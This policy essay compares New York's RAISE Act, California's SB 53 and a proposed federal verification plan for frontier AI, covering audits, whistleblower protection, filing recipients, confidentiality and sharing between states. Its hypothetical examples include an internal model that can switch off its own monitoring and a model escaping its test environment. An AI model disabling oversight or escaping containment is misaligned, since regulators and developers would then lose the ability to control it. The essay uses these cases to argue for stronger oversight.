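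An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and send it to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers would also have had to give two state agencies, including the attorney general's office, access to their unredacted safety protocols. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the Act with California's law. The amended Act no longer requires the audits.

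A proposed second version of the Act would bring back the audits, this time by state-licensed auditors (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). It would also give regulators more authority to examine how developers build their models. Licensing could keep out unqualified auditors, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and that did not make their reports honest.

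California is preparing for AI audits but does not yet require them. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The November recommendations would make outside checks compulsory. According to the Governor of California's announcement, they would also let the state order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. Officials could then act on an auditor's findings, as Gujarat's regulator could.

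ARI wants the federal government to do the checking at first, because it thinks there is no healthy market for private AI verifiers today. One team would test a company's models. Another would examine its safety practices, much as the US Federal Reserve keeps permanent supervisory teams for the largest banks. The testers could find that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the company responding, and the examiners could find that the company never ran the tests it had promised.

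Private verifiers could take over some of this work later. In the final phase of ARI's plan, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. The government would still do some examinations itself and inspect the verifiers' work. This is closer to the Gujarat system than a licence is, because an auditor that went easy on its client would know that another might contradict it.

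### Protection for employees who speak out

Employees can reveal that a summary is false or incomplete without a government inspection. They may know, for example, that a model has access to the training servers or that a promised test never took place.

SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The July 2025 version covered both employees and contractors of large developers. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

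An engineer who maintains a developer's servers might notice that an internal model can switch off its own monitoring. SB 53 may not protect the engineer for reporting this, because tracking such risks is not part of the engineer's job. It would protect a member of the safety team who reported the same problem, but that person might never see it. It would not protect a contractor hired to test the model, who may know more about its dangers than most employees.

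California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, so the engineer would sometimes be protected. But a developer can use a model dangerously without breaking any law. The engineer would have to judge whether the problem was illegal or merely dangerous before deciding whether it was safe to report.

Kwon and Casper note that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Under ARI's plan, federal law would protect whistleblowers, and a report from one could prompt an immediate examination of the company. That would make reporting more worthwhile, because the recipient could check the employee's claim.

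Because the summaries are confidential, an engineer who knows what the model can do probably doesn't know what the company has told Cal OES. Developers could let more of their staff read the summaries, perhaps with the most sensitive details removed. Staff could then correct mistakes before the company files the summaries.

### Which recipient can use the information?

The possible recipients have different strengths.

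| Recipient | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency office | Cal OES | Can coordinate a response to a disaster | Examining technology companies is not its usual work |
| Financial regulator | New York's Department of Financial Services | Can write rules and enforce them | Its experience is mainly with banks and insurers |
| Technical institute | CAISI | Can test a model instead of relying on a summary | Cannot block a release |
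| Workers | Works councils, developers' staff | See how the organisation uses the system every day | Secrecy rules and fear of dismissal |
| Public | Journalists, watchdog groups | Can compare a company's promises with its conduct | Cannot read confidential filings |

An emergency office is a sensible recipient for news that a model is attacking hospitals, but a less obvious one for a quarterly summary, which mostly helps prevent emergencies. A financial regulator knows how to question reluctant companies but may need help judging whether a safety test was any good. CAISI has the technical expertise, so a state regulator could ask it to repeat a test if the state had the right to share the information and the developer gave CAISI access to the model.

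California divides the work among several agencies. KPMG (2026) lists Cal OES as the recipient of reports and the Department of Technology as the agency that reviews the law's definitions each year. The attorney general brings lawsuits. This division could work well if the agencies share information, but SB 53 doesn't make clear whether Cal OES may pass on an internal-use summary. The attorney general therefore might not see a summary that gives a reason to sue.

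New York gives more of these jobs to one body, its financial regulator, which receives the filings, writes detailed rules and can enforce them. The March amendments also reduced the penalties, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so the regulator will depend more on asking good questions than on threatening large fines.

Workers and the public are better suited to checking workplace deployment than to judging the dangers of internal models. A warehouse worker can tell whether a scheduling system leaves enough time to rest, but would struggle to tell whether an internal model could help someone build a weapon. Workers also need a practical way to act on a notice. The WARN Act lets them sue, but few did in its early years, partly because of the cost.

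### How much expertise do regulators have?

New York is still building its team. DIGIT, the Department of Financial Services' new office for the RAISE Act, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). There appear to be no public figures for how many AI specialists either has.

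The same is true of Cal OES, although it has hired at least one expert in the field, a contributor to the Carnegie Endowment's review of SB 53. That review says California will need to respond to the new problems that would arise if AI fully automated AI research. An agency would need people who understand how developers train their models, and the developers can usually pay them far more. ARI suggests giving the federal regulator special powers over hiring and pay, like those of the national laboratories.

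A small team could review the summaries. If a specialist needed two weeks to study each summary and question the developer about it, 20 summaries would take 40 weeks, or most of one person's year. Testing the models would take many more resources. A regulator would need computing power, secure facilities, access to unreleased models, and staff who could design tests that the developer had not thought of. ARI expects that the government could maintain this expertise but would not have enough staff to examine every developer continuously as the industry grows.

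An agency can miss violations if it doesn't use the expertise available to it. New York City's consumer department missed most of the potential violations in the bias audits it reviewed, and it had used neither its own guide nor the city's technology office. A frontier regulator could avoid this by checking a random sample of filings in depth each year, whether or not anyone has complained.

### Should filings be confidential?

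New York will exempt incident reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California exempts its incident reports and internal-use summaries.

Besides protecting secrets, confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank. A company is more likely to admit that its monitoring missed an attack if the admission won't become public or help someone sue it. New York City required employers to publish their bias audits, and auditors said some clients paid for an audit and then withheld it.

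Secrecy does not guarantee honesty. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports only to the regulator and the plant, and many of the readings were still false. Banks' suspicious activity reports are also confidential, but banks still filed reports of little value. The auditors and banks responded to who paid them or what they might be punished for.

Publishing a filing allows many more people to check it. A rival's engineer might recognise that a safety test was too easy, or a former employee might notice that the company had left out a model. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its promises because the promises were public.

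The earlier example shows how to weigh the two effects. Suppose the regulator can inspect only 50 systems. If confidential notices flag 40 of the 50 defective systems and 95 sound ones, the regulator will find about 15 defective systems. If publication makes employers more guarded, so that the notices flag only 20 defective systems and the same 95 sound ones, the regulator will find about nine. Publication would still be better if journalists, researchers and workers found at least seven more defective systems in time. That is plausible for hiring software, which thousands of applicants use, but less likely for a model that nobody outside the developer can test.

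States could publish the date of each summary, the number of models it covers and whether anyone independent checked it, while keeping the details secret. Outsiders could then spot a missing or late filing, and a developer's own staff could notice if the number of models was wrong. The combined annual figures in ARI's plan would not show which company had filed a poor report.

### Sharing reports between states

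Most states have no frontier AI law and receive no internal-use summaries, although a failure at a developer in California could harm people anywhere. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would not need new legislation, because New York gave the job to its financial regulator.

Sharing reports with other states could make up for some of New York's limited capacity. An official in another state might have relevant expertise, or know that a local hospital or power company relies on the model involved. California and Illinois could also compare New York's reports with what developers had told them, and ask a developer to explain any differences in its accounts of the same incident.

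Developers will be able to meet the incident-reporting duty in New York's Act by following a federal rule that the state's regulator considers equivalent, Cooley reports, but they must send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. Sending copies saves developers from writing a second report on the same event and makes it harder for them to give the two governments different accounts.

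The main objection is that more recipients mean more opportunities for a leak. If each of 50 states independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance that at least one would leak it would be about 40 per cent. A well-protected platform could reduce that risk by letting officials read reports without downloading them, but a single successful attack might expose every report. Developers might respond to the risk of leaks by putting less in their summaries, and New York's regulator would then learn less.

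New York could limit this risk by sharing more detail with some states than with others. It could warn every state that a type of model has escaped its test environment, since many could use the warning to protect their own computer systems. It could then send the technical account of how the model escaped only to states with the staff to understand it and the legal power to question the developer.
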